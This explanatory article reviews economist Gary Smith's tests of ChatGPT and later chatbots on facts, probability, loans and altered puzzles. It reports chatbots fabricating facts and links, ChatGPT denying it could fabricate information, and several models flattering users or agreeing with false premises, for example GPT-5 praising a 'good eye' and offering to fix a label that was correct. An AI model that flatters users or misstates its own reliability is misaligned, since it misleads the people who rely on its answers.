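# Gary Smith's Mind Matters essays testing the reasoning of ChatGPT and later chatbots

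## Gary Smith's essays and how he tests chatbots

Since early 2023, the economist Gary Smith has asked chatbots short questions about facts, probability, statistics, finance and simple logic, and published their answers with his commentary. He is the emeritus Fletcher Jones Professor of Economics at Pomona College in California. He taught statistics and investments for more than fifty years and has written about twenty books, among them *The AI Delusion* and *Standard Deviations*, on flawed statistics and the misuse of data. He also has doubts about the business of AI, and in an interview for Pomona College's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble* he discussed AI share prices as a bubble like the dot-com bubble of 2000.

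Smith has tested chatbots including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini (at first called Bard) and DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of that name. Each lets people converse with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that ChatGPT was the first LLM chatbot the general public could easily use. Smith published a test of it about three months after its release. In 2022 he had already tried trick questions on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. He recalled on a Pomona College podcast that when he asked GPT-3 about walking downstairs backwards with closed eyes, its reply was a question about whether he had a television.

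Most of the essays appeared in Mind Matters, an online outlet for news and analysis about human and artificial intelligence. The Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, part of the Discovery Institute in Seattle, runs the outlet and lists Smith as a senior fellow. The outlet's *About* page names Robert J. Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University, as the center's director and the science journalist Denyse O'Leary as editor of the written site. The center says its mission is to explore the benefits and challenges of AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism" and that it wants to help people realize they are not machines.

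A publisher with that commitment has a reason to welcome stories of machine failure and is likely to print more of them than a neutral outlet would. That affects which results reach the public, but not whether a particular answer was wrong, because anyone can check the answers to most of Smith's questions with a reference book or a calculator.

### Competence rather than intelligence

In February 2023, Smith argued in the Mind Matters essay *Let's Take the "I" Out of AI* that the debate between enthusiasts and sceptics over whether ChatGPT was intelligent was a distraction. People used too many different tests of intelligence: accurate arithmetic (which a pocket calculator can do), reciting facts, logical reasoning, getting a joke, and planning ahead by bringing the right tools for a task. Some held that only biological beings could be intelligent, while others complained that the standard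 kept changing. Smith traced the confusion to the 1956 Dartmouth summer conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name and proposed that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence.

He asked instead "whether computers have the competence to be trusted to perform specific tasks". Firms and courts already used algorithms to hire people, approve loans, set insurance rates and decide prison sentences, and he feared that people impressed by a chatbot's fluency would let computers make even more of these decisions.

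The shift from intelligence to competence makes the dispute easier to settle. People can argue endlessly about the 2022 claim by Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas that "statistics do amount to understanding", but they can check whether a chatbot values a stream of payments correctly. A question about competence does have to specify the task, how often the system gets it right, and how much harm a mistake does. Smith named no pass mark in 2023. He came closer on the 2025 podcast when discussing self-driving cars, where a success rate of 80% or 90% is useless if the failures run over children, and the last few per cent are the hardest to achieve. By the same reasoning, a much lower rate might be enough for drafting a birthday message.

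Right after his question, he also wrote that the answer would sometimes be yes, often no, and "never found in conversations with text-generators". This is odd, since his own evidence consists of such conversations. He probably means that a bad answer can show that a chatbot shouldn't be trusted with a task, but because a good answer may be luck or a remembered solution, it can't show that the chatbot should be trusted.

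Smith also did not keep strictly to the narrower question. The title of his October 2025 essay, Mind Matters' *Large Language Models: Inconsistent Because They're Unintelligent* (2025), again uses the word he had wanted to drop. Three months later, in Mind Matters' *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* (2026), he separated the two ideas again. His example was TurboTax, an American tax-return program that uses an LLM to write the text users see but relies on experts to do the calculations and choose the questions. He wrote that he would call it useful but not intelligent.

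### How a chatbot produces an answer

An LLM handles text in small chunks called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. The first stage of training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well which token follows a given stretch of text. Mikey Dickerson, a former Google engineer who joined Smith on the podcast, illustrated this with "Four score and seven". Nearly everyone who knows the Gettysburg Address will continue with "years ago". A sentence could instead say that four score and seven is an unlucky score at cricket, but such a sentence hardly ever occurs, so a model trained on existing text gives it a very low probability.

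To answer a prompt, the question or instruction that a user types, the model works out a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. In symbols, if the answer consists of the tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, then

P(answer | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

LLMs resemble the autoregressive models that economists know, which forecast the next value of a series, such as quarterly output, from the values before it. In *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, Askitas (2025) uses this comparison to explain to labour economists why LLMs have a random element.

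The randomness enters when the software picks the token. It usually samples, which means it draws from the candidates partly at random instead of always taking the most probable one, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Suppose an answer depends on one word, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. Someone who asks twice, in separate conversations, will get contradictory answers with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Each later token also depends on the earlier ones, so a model that has drawn "no" will tend to give reasons for "no", in the same confident tone it would have used for "yes". Developers can reduce the randomness. If they made the software always take the most probable token, the answers, right or wrong, would be almost identical each time.

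A model trained only to predict text can continue a passage but will not necessarily answer questions well. Developers therefore add post-training, which is further training that uses human feedback, expert answers or automatic rewards. Smith said on the podcast that in the human part of this training, people feed the model questions, reject the bad answers and make it try again. In April 2025, in Mind Matters' *Large Language Models: A Lack-of-Progress Report*, he credited much of the improvement in factual accuracy to thousands of experts who do this work. He argued that if the accuracy comes from experts correcting errors, nobody should rely on a chatbot for prompts that the experts did not foresee.

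His account gives less room to the automatic part. A developer can let a model attempt a mathematics problem many times, have a program check the results, and strengthen whatever led to the correct ones. No expert needs to have anticipated the particular question. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) sets newer models trained by trial and error against the older picture of LLMs as plain text-predictors. The article opens with Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur who used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a mathematical question that had stood for 60 years. The chatbot found the main logical step and mathematicians verified it. (The article's own subject is a new test on which some newer models seem less smart than older ones, so it is no simple tale of progress.)

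In January 2026, Smith still called LLMs "stochastic text predictors—nothing more". The phrase accurately describes how they produce words, one after another and partly by chance. But it is a weak argument about what they can do, because a machine that picks its words by probability has evidently contributed the key step of a sound proof. Only tests can settle which tasks a chatbot does well, so the strength of Smith's case depends on how he runs his.

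### How Smith runs a test

Smith writes most of the prompts himself or adapts them from well-known puzzles and his own teaching exercises. He usually gives each prompt once, compares the reply with the answer he considers correct, and prints excerpts with comments on where the reasoning fails. When a reply looks doubtful, he asks follow-up questions. In February 2023 he asked ChatGPT how many bears Russia had sent into space, then what the bears were called, then for references, and each reply gave him something new to check. Other prompts contain a trap from the start. He told several chatbots that he had invented a new form of tic-tac-toe in which the ordinary grid is rotated by 90 degrees, and asked whether it would be better to rotate it to the right or to the left.

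On the podcast, Smith openly counted himself among the people who construct such prompts as a hobby, and said it was fun to think of ways to trick GPT-3. This approach works well for testing universal claims. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5 felt like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim about *any* topic, even if Smith went looking for it.

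The method is much weaker for estimating reliability, meaning how often a system answers correctly across repeated attempts and reworded versions of a question. If a chatbot answers a certain question correctly with probability p on each attempt, the chance of n wrong answers in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 5% standard of statistical testing, one wrong answer in one attempt rules out only values of p above 0.95, so the chatbot Smith tested could still be right nine times in ten. Three wrong answers in three attempts rule out values above about 0.63, which still leaves a wide range. Both figures assume that Smith reports every answer he gets. They don't apply if he tried several prompts and kept the most striking failure.

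Smith sometimes repeated a question. In February 2023 he posed a version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors, with ten doors instead of three. He asked it three times and got three different wrong answers. The clearest exception to his usual practice is the October 2025 test, in which he gave five models the first exercise from each of two collections he had published, one in statistics and one in investments. He ran each exercise twice per model, in a new chat each time so that earlier replies could not influence later ones. He printed his model answers, marked all 20 results as right or wrong in a table, and linked to the complete transcripts, so readers can check the grading. When only excerpts are available, readers must trust Smith that the rest of the reply did not correct the error. They must also accept his model answer, which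 is riskier for questions that call for advice, such as those about a pension, than for simple factual counts.

In Mind Matters' *The Core Problem with Large Language Models* (2026), Smith reported a different complaint from some of his correspondents, that nobody would ever ask a chatbot to evaluate anything as pointless as a rotated tic-tac-toe grid. Smith regards failures on such tests as symptoms of inherent unreliability, not as glitches that developers can easily repair. The complaint still has some force, because his own question in 2023 was about specific tasks, and nobody needs help judging a rotated grid. It has little force against his tests on statistics and investment, because students and savers do ask chatbots about those subjects.

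### The tests from 2023 to 2026

The table lists the main tests. Where an essay's exact date is uncertain, the table gives a period based on the models the essay names and its place in the running lists on Mind Matters' *Gary Smith* page.

| Date | Chatbots | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | ChatGPT | Facts (bears in space); what a pronoun refers to; the Monty Hall problem with three and with ten doors |
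| Early to mid-2024 | Copilot and other chatbots | Bears in space again; ninth-grade mathematics; a river-crossing puzzle with a boat and a goat; financial advice |
| By January 2025 | ChatGPT and its competitors | Connections, a game of sorting words into groups |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI o1, Copilot, Gemini Flash, DeepSeek | Tic-tac-toe |
| Second half of 2025 | GPT-5 | Several examples, including a drawing of a possum with labelled body parts |
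| October 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5, Copilot, DeepSeek | One statistics exercise and one investment exercise, each given twice |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 | Labelled drawings of a possum, a kangaroo and a rabbit, with repeats and small changes to the prompt |

In the first half of 2025, Smith also returned to the Monty Hall problem and to financial advice, according to the later list on Mind Matters' *Gary Smith* page. He and Jeffrey Funk tested chatbots' critical thinking in an article for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, a newspaper for American universities. Mind Matters summarizes the article on its page *Gary Smith (at Chronicle of Higher Education)*. The statistics blog that published *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026) has pointed readers to Smith's pieces on AI since 2021.

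The names in the middle column stand for very different systems. In February 2023, ChatGPT was less than three months old, and Smith warned that OpenAI's staff might have changed its answers by the time anyone read his essay. Unlike the earlier prompts, the January 2026 drawing prompts also test whether a chatbot can produce a picture and label it correctly.

In his June 2026 Mind Matters essay, *Are AI Developers As Smart As They Are Made Out To Be?*, Smith writes about the people who build and promote chatbots instead of presenting a new test. He mocks the companies that ranked their employees by how many tokens they used.

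## Confident errors about facts, probability and money

Smith's essays describe three kinds of chatbot error. A chatbot may make up a fact, name or reference, which is called a fabrication or, more commonly, a hallucination. It may choose a sensible method but make a mistake in carrying it out. Or it may calculate more or less correctly but still give bad advice, because the number doesn't settle the question. Readers can catch most fabrications by checking an encyclopedia, and can find mistakes in a derivation by redoing the steps. A wrong choice of method is harder to catch because the calculations look correct.

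### Bears in space

In the exchange that Mind Matters published in February 2023, ChatGPT said Russia had sent about 49 bears into space since 1957, though Russia has sent none. When Smith asked for names, it gave seven: Alyosha, Ugolek, Zvezdochka, Strelka, Belka, Pushinka and Vladimir. When he asked for a reference, it gave a link to a National Geographic article that does not exist. Most of the names belong to dogs. Belka, Strelka, Zvezdochka and Ugolek flew on Soviet spacecraft in the 1960s, and Pushinka was one of Strelka's puppies. ChatGPT apparently took true material about Soviet space dogs and applied it to bears.

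Smith got other numbers in other conversations, including 5 and 52, each with invented names and references. One dead link looked like one to a 1992 New York Times article about two bears orbiting the Earth for 15 years. His wording may have contributed to these answers, since "how many" presupposes that there were some. *ChatGPT Fabricated Links* (2023), from ACERT, a teaching centre at the City University of New York, records a similar conversation about the first bear in space. When the user said the links seemed fabricated, ChatGPT apologized, denied that it had "the ability to fabricate information", and offered another National Geographic article, "The First Bear in Space: A Cold War Mystery".

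In *Internet Pollution*, a January 2024 Mind Matters essay, Smith reported asking the question of Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Copilot repeated the claim about 49 bears almost word for word, with the same seven names in the same order. Of the four web pages it cited, three discussed ChatGPT's false claims about bears, and the fourth was a history of Russian space dogs. Two of the three pages about ChatGPT's claims were by Smith or quoted him.

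Smith took this as an example of a feedback loop that he and Jeffrey Funk had predicted, in which chatbots fill the internet with falsehoods and later models train on them. A simpler explanation fits just as well. Copilot searches the web while answering, so it could have copied the claim from a page without any model having trained on it. Some kind of copying is very likely, because ChatGPT's own numbers had varied so much.

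Web search can also spread false claims on a larger scale. In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots on false stories in the news. The chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology outlet. NewsGuard explained that chatbots used to decline some questions but now answer them from live search results, which may be full of disinformation. The Decoder reports that Copilot repeated false claims 36.67% of the time and Claude 10%.

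### Why models fabricate

Smith attributes these errors to LLMs predicting likely words without knowing what the words mean. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue for a different cause in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They point out that people also produce one word at a time, and their proof doesn't depend on next-word prediction. Three of the four work at OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the problem as fixable, but their argument is mathematical and can be checked.

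They compare two tasks: producing a true statement, and judging whether a given statement is true. Let *err* be the share of a model's statements that are false, and let *m* be the share of true and false statements that the same model would sort wrongly in an evenly mixed test. They prove that

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid answers, |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Take a stranger's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates for the one right date, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and the first stage of training tends to keep δ small. A model that knows nothing about the stranger sorts about half the statements wrongly. With m near ½, the formula implies that nearly every birthday it states will be false.

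Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but birthdays don't. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The question about bears is slightly different because the true answer is "none", which people rarely write down.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, which beats zero. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

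p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9 a mistake costs nine points, so answering on a coin-flip's confidence loses four points on average.

Human annotators add to the problem because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Training on their preferences therefore rewards models for sounding confident. Researchers disagree about whether developers can ever eliminate fabrication. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can avoid it on all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions, do arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise say that it doesn't know. Such a system would never fabricate, but there would be little demand for it.

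### How often they still do it

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often AI systems invent web addresses, the kind of error in Smith's National Geographic link. They collected 53,090 addresses cited by ten models and research agents, most of them from 2024 and 2025. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy from any date. Some real pages never reach the archive, so a few of the addresses counted as invented may have existed. The share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in the final answers fell below 1%.

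A link checker is an easy fix for dead links, but it would not have caught Copilot's answer about the bears. It tests only whether a page exists, so pages discussing the false claim would pass.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models were right only slightly more often than wrong. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition of the benchmark, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon the lowest rate, 4%. Argon isn't among the three leaders on the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones,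 so its low rate is probably due partly to declining many questions. Fabrication has clearly become rarer since Smith's bear example, but how often it happens still depends heavily on the model.

### The three cards

In April 2023, Smith described a probability problem in the Salon article *ChatGPT and its ilk are still "fake" intelligence*. A box holds three cards. One is red on both sides, one is blue on both sides, and one is red on one side and green on the other. You draw a card at random, look at one side at random, and see red. What is the probability that the other side is green?

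The answer is 1/3. You could be looking at any of three red sides, all equally likely, and only one of them belongs to the red-green card. Many people say 1/2 because two cards remain possible. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, also gives 1/3. The probability of drawing the red-red card and seeing red is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The probability of drawing the red-green card and seeing red is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The total probability of seeing red is therefore 1/2, so the probability that a card showing red is the red-green one is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3.

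ChatGPT took the longer route, and Smith divided its answer into nine steps. In step 3 it swapped two probabilities, giving 1/6 to the red-red card and 1/3 to the red-green card. The swap did not change their total of 1/2 or affect the final answer. In step 5 ChatGPT gave the probability that the hidden side is green as 1/3, which is the chance of drawing the red-green card. It should have halved this, because that card could land either way up. In step 6 it gave the probability of seeing red, given green on the back, as 0. The correct value is 1, because the only card with a green side is red on the other. Multiplying by 0 made ChatGPT's final answer 0.

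ChatGPT's answer of 0 contradicted step 2, where it had correctly said that the red-green card was still possible and that the card's other side would then be green. Correcting step 6 alone would have given 2/3, which is also wrong. Google's Bard gave a shorter answer, which Smith also marked wrong but did not print.

### Exam questions and lentils

The month before, in *Text Generators, Education, and Critical Thinking*, Smith had tried ChatGPT on his own statistics exams. It correctly answered two midterm questions that GPT-3 had failed. Smith posts his exams and answers online, so he couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had improved or had been trained on these questions. He then tried a final exam that he had given after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT got some of the questions right, though he doesn't say how many.

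One question concerned a method for predicting divorce. Researchers had applied it to 204 couples. Of the 167 who stayed married, the method had correctly predicted 123; of the 37 who divorced, it had correctly predicted 17. Smith asked how likely a couple was to divorce if the method had predicted divorce. The missing numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Divorced | Still married | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
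| Predicted to divorce | 17 | 44 | 61 |
| Predicted to stay married | 20 | 123 | 143 |
| Total | 37 | 167 | 204 |

The correct answer is 17/61, or 28%. ChatGPT said 46%. Smith doesn't explain where that came from, but 17/37 is 46%, so ChatGPT probably reversed the conditional probability and calculated how often the method had predicted divorce among couples who did divorce. People make the same mistake with medical tests when they confuse the chance that a sick person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is sick.

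Some of the other final-exam questions are weaker evidence. Smith asked why one should be sceptical of the original divorce study, and marked ChatGPT down for omitting HARKing, which means forming a hypothesis after the results are known. But its essay mentioned overfitting and lack of replication, which are closely related objections. He also asked students to explain why golfers' scores in two successive years correlated at 0.38 overall but only 0.04 among the top 15. The expected choice was "the paradox of luck and skill", a term his students knew from class. It means that luck decides more of the result when players are almost equally skilled. ChatGPT chose the law of large numbers, which is irrelevant here.

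A school problem produced a wider spread of wrong answers. In *Why Chatbots (LLMs) Flunk Routine Grade 9 Math Tests* (Mind Matters, early 2024), Smith discussed a question from a University of Waterloo exam. Of 100 students, 68 like lentils, 53 like chickpeas and 6 like neither. How many like both? Since 94 like at least one, the answer is 68 + 53 − 94 = 27. A reader had given the problem to Gemini four times and got 34, 32, 15 and 15. Smith tried Gemini once more and got 10.5. ChatGPT 3.5 answered −46 and Copilot answered 21.

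Copilot used 100 where it needed 94. Gemini made the same mistake and also simplified 68 − x + 53 − x + x incorrectly, getting 121 − 2x instead of 121 − x. Gemini and ChatGPT both flagged their answers as impossible but attributed the problem to the question.

### The car loan

In August 2025 Smith told GPT-5 that he needed $24,000 for a car and asked whether to borrow it for one year at 10% or for 20 years at 1%. GPT-5 compared the total interest and recommended the one-year loan to anyone who could afford the payments. Smith says in Mind Matters' *What Kind of a “PhD-level Expert” Is ChatGPT 5.0?* that this was one of only three prompts he gave GPT-5, and that he reported all three.

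The monthly payment on a loan of P dollars over n months, at a monthly interest rate r, is P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ). For the two loans this gives:

| | 1 year at 10% | 20 years at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $2,109.98 | $110.37 |
| Total interest | about $1,320 | about $2,490 |
| Present value of all payments at 5% | about $24,650 | about $16,720 |

GPT-5 was right that the long loan costs more interest, by about $1,170, but it wrongly treated a dollar paid in 2045 as equal to a dollar paid next month. Money in hand can earn a return, so a later payment is less of a burden. Economists call this the time value of money. To compare payments made at different times, they divide a payment due in k months by (1 + i)ᵏ, where i is the monthly return the borrower could earn. The result is the payment's present value. At a return of 5% a year, the present value of the payments on the long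 loan is about $7,900 less than that of the payments on the short one.

Smith correctly puts the break-even return at 0.48%. During the first year, the borrower with the long loan pays $1,999.61 less each month and can save about $23,995. The remaining 228 payments total about $25,165, so the savings have to earn only $1,170 as the borrower draws them down over 19 years, which takes a return of 0.48% a year.

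Some of Smith's readers checked GPT-5's arithmetic, found it nearly right, and assumed the advice was sound. David Stein, who hosts the podcast Money for the Rest of Us, repeated the question in October 2025 and got the same recommendation. When he pasted in Smith's criticism, ChatGPT immediately agreed, calculated present values of $24,679 and $16,451, which were slightly off, and recommended the long loan. It could apply the right method once someone named it, but the reversal doesn't show that it would have used the method unprompted, and chatbots tend to agree with whoever corrects them.

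Smith's expected answer depends on the unstated assumption that the borrower will save or invest the difference or use it to pay off higher-interest debt. Someone who spends it will pay $1,170 more in interest and still owe about $18,400 after five years, quite possibly more than the car is worth. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recommends looking at total cost, and its *How do I compare auto loan offers?* warns that longer loans mean more interest. But the example there uses a 4.75% rate for every loan length, whereas GPT-5 applied that kind of advice to two loans whose rates differ tenfold.

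A student of Max Yong, who teaches personal finance at Harvard, found a better argument that doesn't depend on an investment return. Yong asked his class to use AI to choose between a car loan at 10% for one year and one at 2% for ten years. He writes in a column for the Australian newspaper The Age, reposted by QOSHE as *Using AI for money advice?* (2026), that the chatbots favoured the 10% loan. Only one student in forty objected, pointing out that a borrower could take the 2% loan and pay it off in a year. With Smith's loans, this would cut the interest from $1,320 to about $130, if the lender charges nothing for early repayment.

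### What recurred in the finance tests

Smith had asked almost the same question in April 2024, in his Mind Matters essay *Large Language Models Are Often Wrong, Never in Doubt*. ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and Copilot all chose a one-year loan at 9% over a ten-year loan at 1%. On $24,000, total interest would differ by only about $44. Gemini added that inflation would make the long loan more expensive, but inflation helps borrowers because they repay in dollars that buy less.

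All three chatbots calculated the return on a life insurance policy without accounting for how long the insured person might live, and ChatGPT's answer was 11,878%. They also didn't account for how long a resident might stay in a retirement home that charged $3,500 a month plus a nonrefundable $316,000 on entry. Over ten years, even ignoring interest, the entry fee adds $2,633 a month and brings the true monthly cost to about $6,130. Gemini's answer was that the fee reduced the monthly rent to $2,422.

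In March 2025 Smith and two Pomona students, Isaac Warshaw and Valentina Liberman, gave 12 questions to four newer models. In their Mind Matters essay that April, *LLMs Still Cannot be Trusted for Financial Advice*, they gave half a point for sound analysis with wrong arithmetic and a full point if both were right. ChatGPT-4o scored 5 out of 12, DeepSeek-V2 scored 4, Grok 3 Beta scored 3 and Gemini 2 scored 1.5. The numbers were less extreme than in 2024, when Gemini had put the first-year return on buying a home at −530%. The four answers now ranged from −6.68% to −16.33%, but they still ignored the rent that a homeowner no longer pays.

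Another error about the time value of money involved a $999.99 television offered for 12 monthly payments of $175.50. DeepSeek divided the extra $1,106.01 by the price and reported an annual interest rate of 110.6%. That would be right only if the buyer owed the full price all year. Because the debt shrinks with every payment, the true rate is 166%, or 213% if the first payment is due at purchase. ChatGPT's estimate, "likely over 100%", was vaguer but correct.

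Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Smith's questions on a named 2026 model. Yong's loan exercise comes closest, but he doesn't identify the chatbots. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues studied newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in *AI Financial Advice* (2026). They had a representative sample of adults write their own requests for advice, then simulated the results of following the models' advice for life. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the quality of the advice depended on the question. People with little financial knowledge told the models less about their situation, and following the resulting advice left their simulated counterparts nearly $50,000 poorer by age 60.

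## Altered puzzles and the difference between recalling and reasoning

Smith could not tell whether ChatGPT had worked out the answers to his old exam questions or had seen the answers he posted online. Altered puzzles can help distinguish between the two. The tester changes a well-known problem so that its usual answer no longer applies. If a model solves the original but gives the same answer to the altered version, it has probably recalled the solution without checking that it fits. Any other wrong answer is less informative, because the model may have tried to solve the new problem and made a mistake. A right answer is also inconclusive, because popular variations are online too.

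### Monty Hall with ten doors and with two

In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize and offers a switch. The first pick is right 1/3 of the time, and the host's move doesn't change that, so switching wins 2/3 of the time. ChatGPT gave this answer in February 2023 to a version with $10,000 and two bags of goldfish, although its explanation included the contestant's door among the doors to switch to.

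Smith then changed the number of doors to ten and asked three times. According to Mind Matters, ChatGPT first put the chance of winning at 1/8 with a switch and 1/10 without, and advised against switching because 1/8 was supposedly lower. The second time it said 71.1% with a switch and 10% without, and the third time 87.5% and 0%. Smith printed neither the ten-door prompt nor the correct answer, which depends on how many doors the host opens. With n doors, the prize is behind one of the doors the contestant didn't pick with probability (n − 1)/n. If the host opens k of those, n − 1 − k stay closed, and the chance of winning by switching to one of them is

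(n − 1)/n × 1/(n − 1 − k).

If the host opens one of ten doors, the chance of winning by switching is 9/10 × 1/8, or 11.25%. If he opens eight, it is 9/10 × 1, or 90%. None of ChatGPT's three answers matches either figure. The first was close to 11.25%, and its main error was ranking 1/8 below 1/10. None of the answers was 2/3, the well-known solution to the original puzzle, so they suggest that ChatGPT couldn't solve the new problem more than that it was recalling the old one.

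The clearest case of recall came on January 11, 2025, when Smith gave a two-door version of the Monty Hall problem to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, meaning it generates intermediate working before it answers. The contestant picks door 1, and the host shows a goat behind door 2. The car must be behind door 1, so switching can't win. Smith reports in Mind Matters' *AGI Is Not Already Here. LLMs Are Still Not Even Intelligent* that o1 called this "the classic Monty Hall Problem", added a door 3 that the prompt never mentioned, and answered 2/3.

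Two months later a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, did better with more doors. *Intelligence Requires More Than Following Instructions* (Mind Matters, 2025) reports that it was right for four, five and ten doors. It used the formula above for a host who opens one door, which gives 3/8, 4/15 and 9/80. With two doors it answered 1/2. Smith took this as proof that it was following a chain of calculations from its training without understanding it. But GPT-4o mini's answer did account for there being only two doors. Its mistake was different from o1's. It averaged over the car's two possible starting places and ignored that the open door had ruled one out.

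Smith explains the three-door answer by arguing that the contestant learns nothing useful from seeing the goat, because at least one of the other doors had to hide one. This argument works only because the host deliberately avoids the car. Suppose he instead opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to reveal a goat. The probability that the contestant's door hides the car and a goat appears is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The probability that another door hides the car and a goat appears is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The two cases are equally likely, so switching wins half the time. This variation would have been a good test because it keeps the three doors and changes only the host's knowledge.

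Answers to an altered river-crossing puzzle showed equally clear signs of recall. In the traditional version, a man must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat too small for all of them. Abhijit Mahabal, an engineer at Pinterest with a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science, asked ChatGPT how a man and a goat with a boat could cross. They can simply get in the boat and cross together. ChatGPT had the man go back and forth and finally take across a cabbage that the question hadn't mentioned. Smith describes this exchange in the Mind Matters essay *A Man, A Boat, and a Goat — and a Chatbot!* (2024), where he reports that ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini also included needless trips. Copilot had the man leave the boat on the far bank and walk back.

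### A rotated board and relabelled chess pieces

Smith's tic-tac-toe question differs in that it has no famous answer for a model to recall. It tests whether a chatbot notices that the supposed novelty, rotating an empty three-by-three grid by 90 degrees, changes nothing.

In January 2025, o1 replied that the gameplay "might remain the same" but that the new perspective could be a novel experience. Smith asked whether to rotate the board to the right or to the left. o1 suggested right for an approachable game and left for a more complex one, which it recommended for expert players. Copilot, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek gave similar advice. DeepSeek said a left rotation would do more to break experts' "muscle memory".

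GPT-5 did better in August 2025, though Smith gave it little credit. In the transcript published in Mind Matters' *ChatGPT-5 Tries Out “Rotated” Tic-Tac-Toe. You Be the Judge…* (2025), it wrote twice that the rotated game is mathematically the same, because every winning line turns into another winning line. But it was wrong about how the board looks to people. It wrote that the rotation would disrupt players' habits and, when asked, ranked a right turn as the most confusing, then a left turn, then a half turn. One reason it gave was that a right turn moves the top row to the right-hand column. That change would be visible if the squares held marks or numbers, but not on an empty grid.

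Mahabal had tried a similar trick on o1 with chess. In his "NB-inverted chess", knights and bishops swap both starting squares and moves, so the piece next to the rook still moves like a knight and only its shape and name differ. o1's answer was that the game added "a fresh layer of complexity". At the suggestion of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, Mahabal then added that the knight would now look like a bishop and the bishop like a knight. This restored the ordinary board, with only the two names changed. After 28 seconds, o1 produced 1,406 words of advice about unfamiliar dynamics.

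Smith's critics object that such prompts presuppose a real change and invite the chatbot to agree. The statistician Andrew Gelman posted the January test on his blog as *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe*, and a reader commented that post-training makes chatbots helpful assistants that play along with trick questions. The reader wrote that a chatbot would answer correctly if asked directly whether the rotated game is equivalent to the original. Gelman replied that playing along was Smith's point, because many people credit chatbots with an understanding they don't have.

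The objection fits o1's behaviour well. o1 had raised the possibility that nothing changes, but dropped it after Smith asked which direction was better. This is still a fault for someone seeking advice, since people often ask questions that rest on a mistake. Smith gives a plainer example in the Mind Matters essay *GPT 5.0 Doesn’t Understand But Is Eager to Please*. He asked GPT-5 why the foot label in a drawing was pointing at a shoulder. The label was fine, but GPT-5 praised his "good eye" and offered to correct it.

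Smith claims that the chatbots don't understand the rotation, but they could also answer wrongly because they agree too readily with the question's premise. A question that doesn't assume the rotation changes anything would help distinguish these explanations. Smith came close to asking one when he asked GPT-5 whether the rotation made it harder for humans to play well. GPT-5 could have answered "no" but said "yes", which is better evidence for his claim than o1's choice between left and right.

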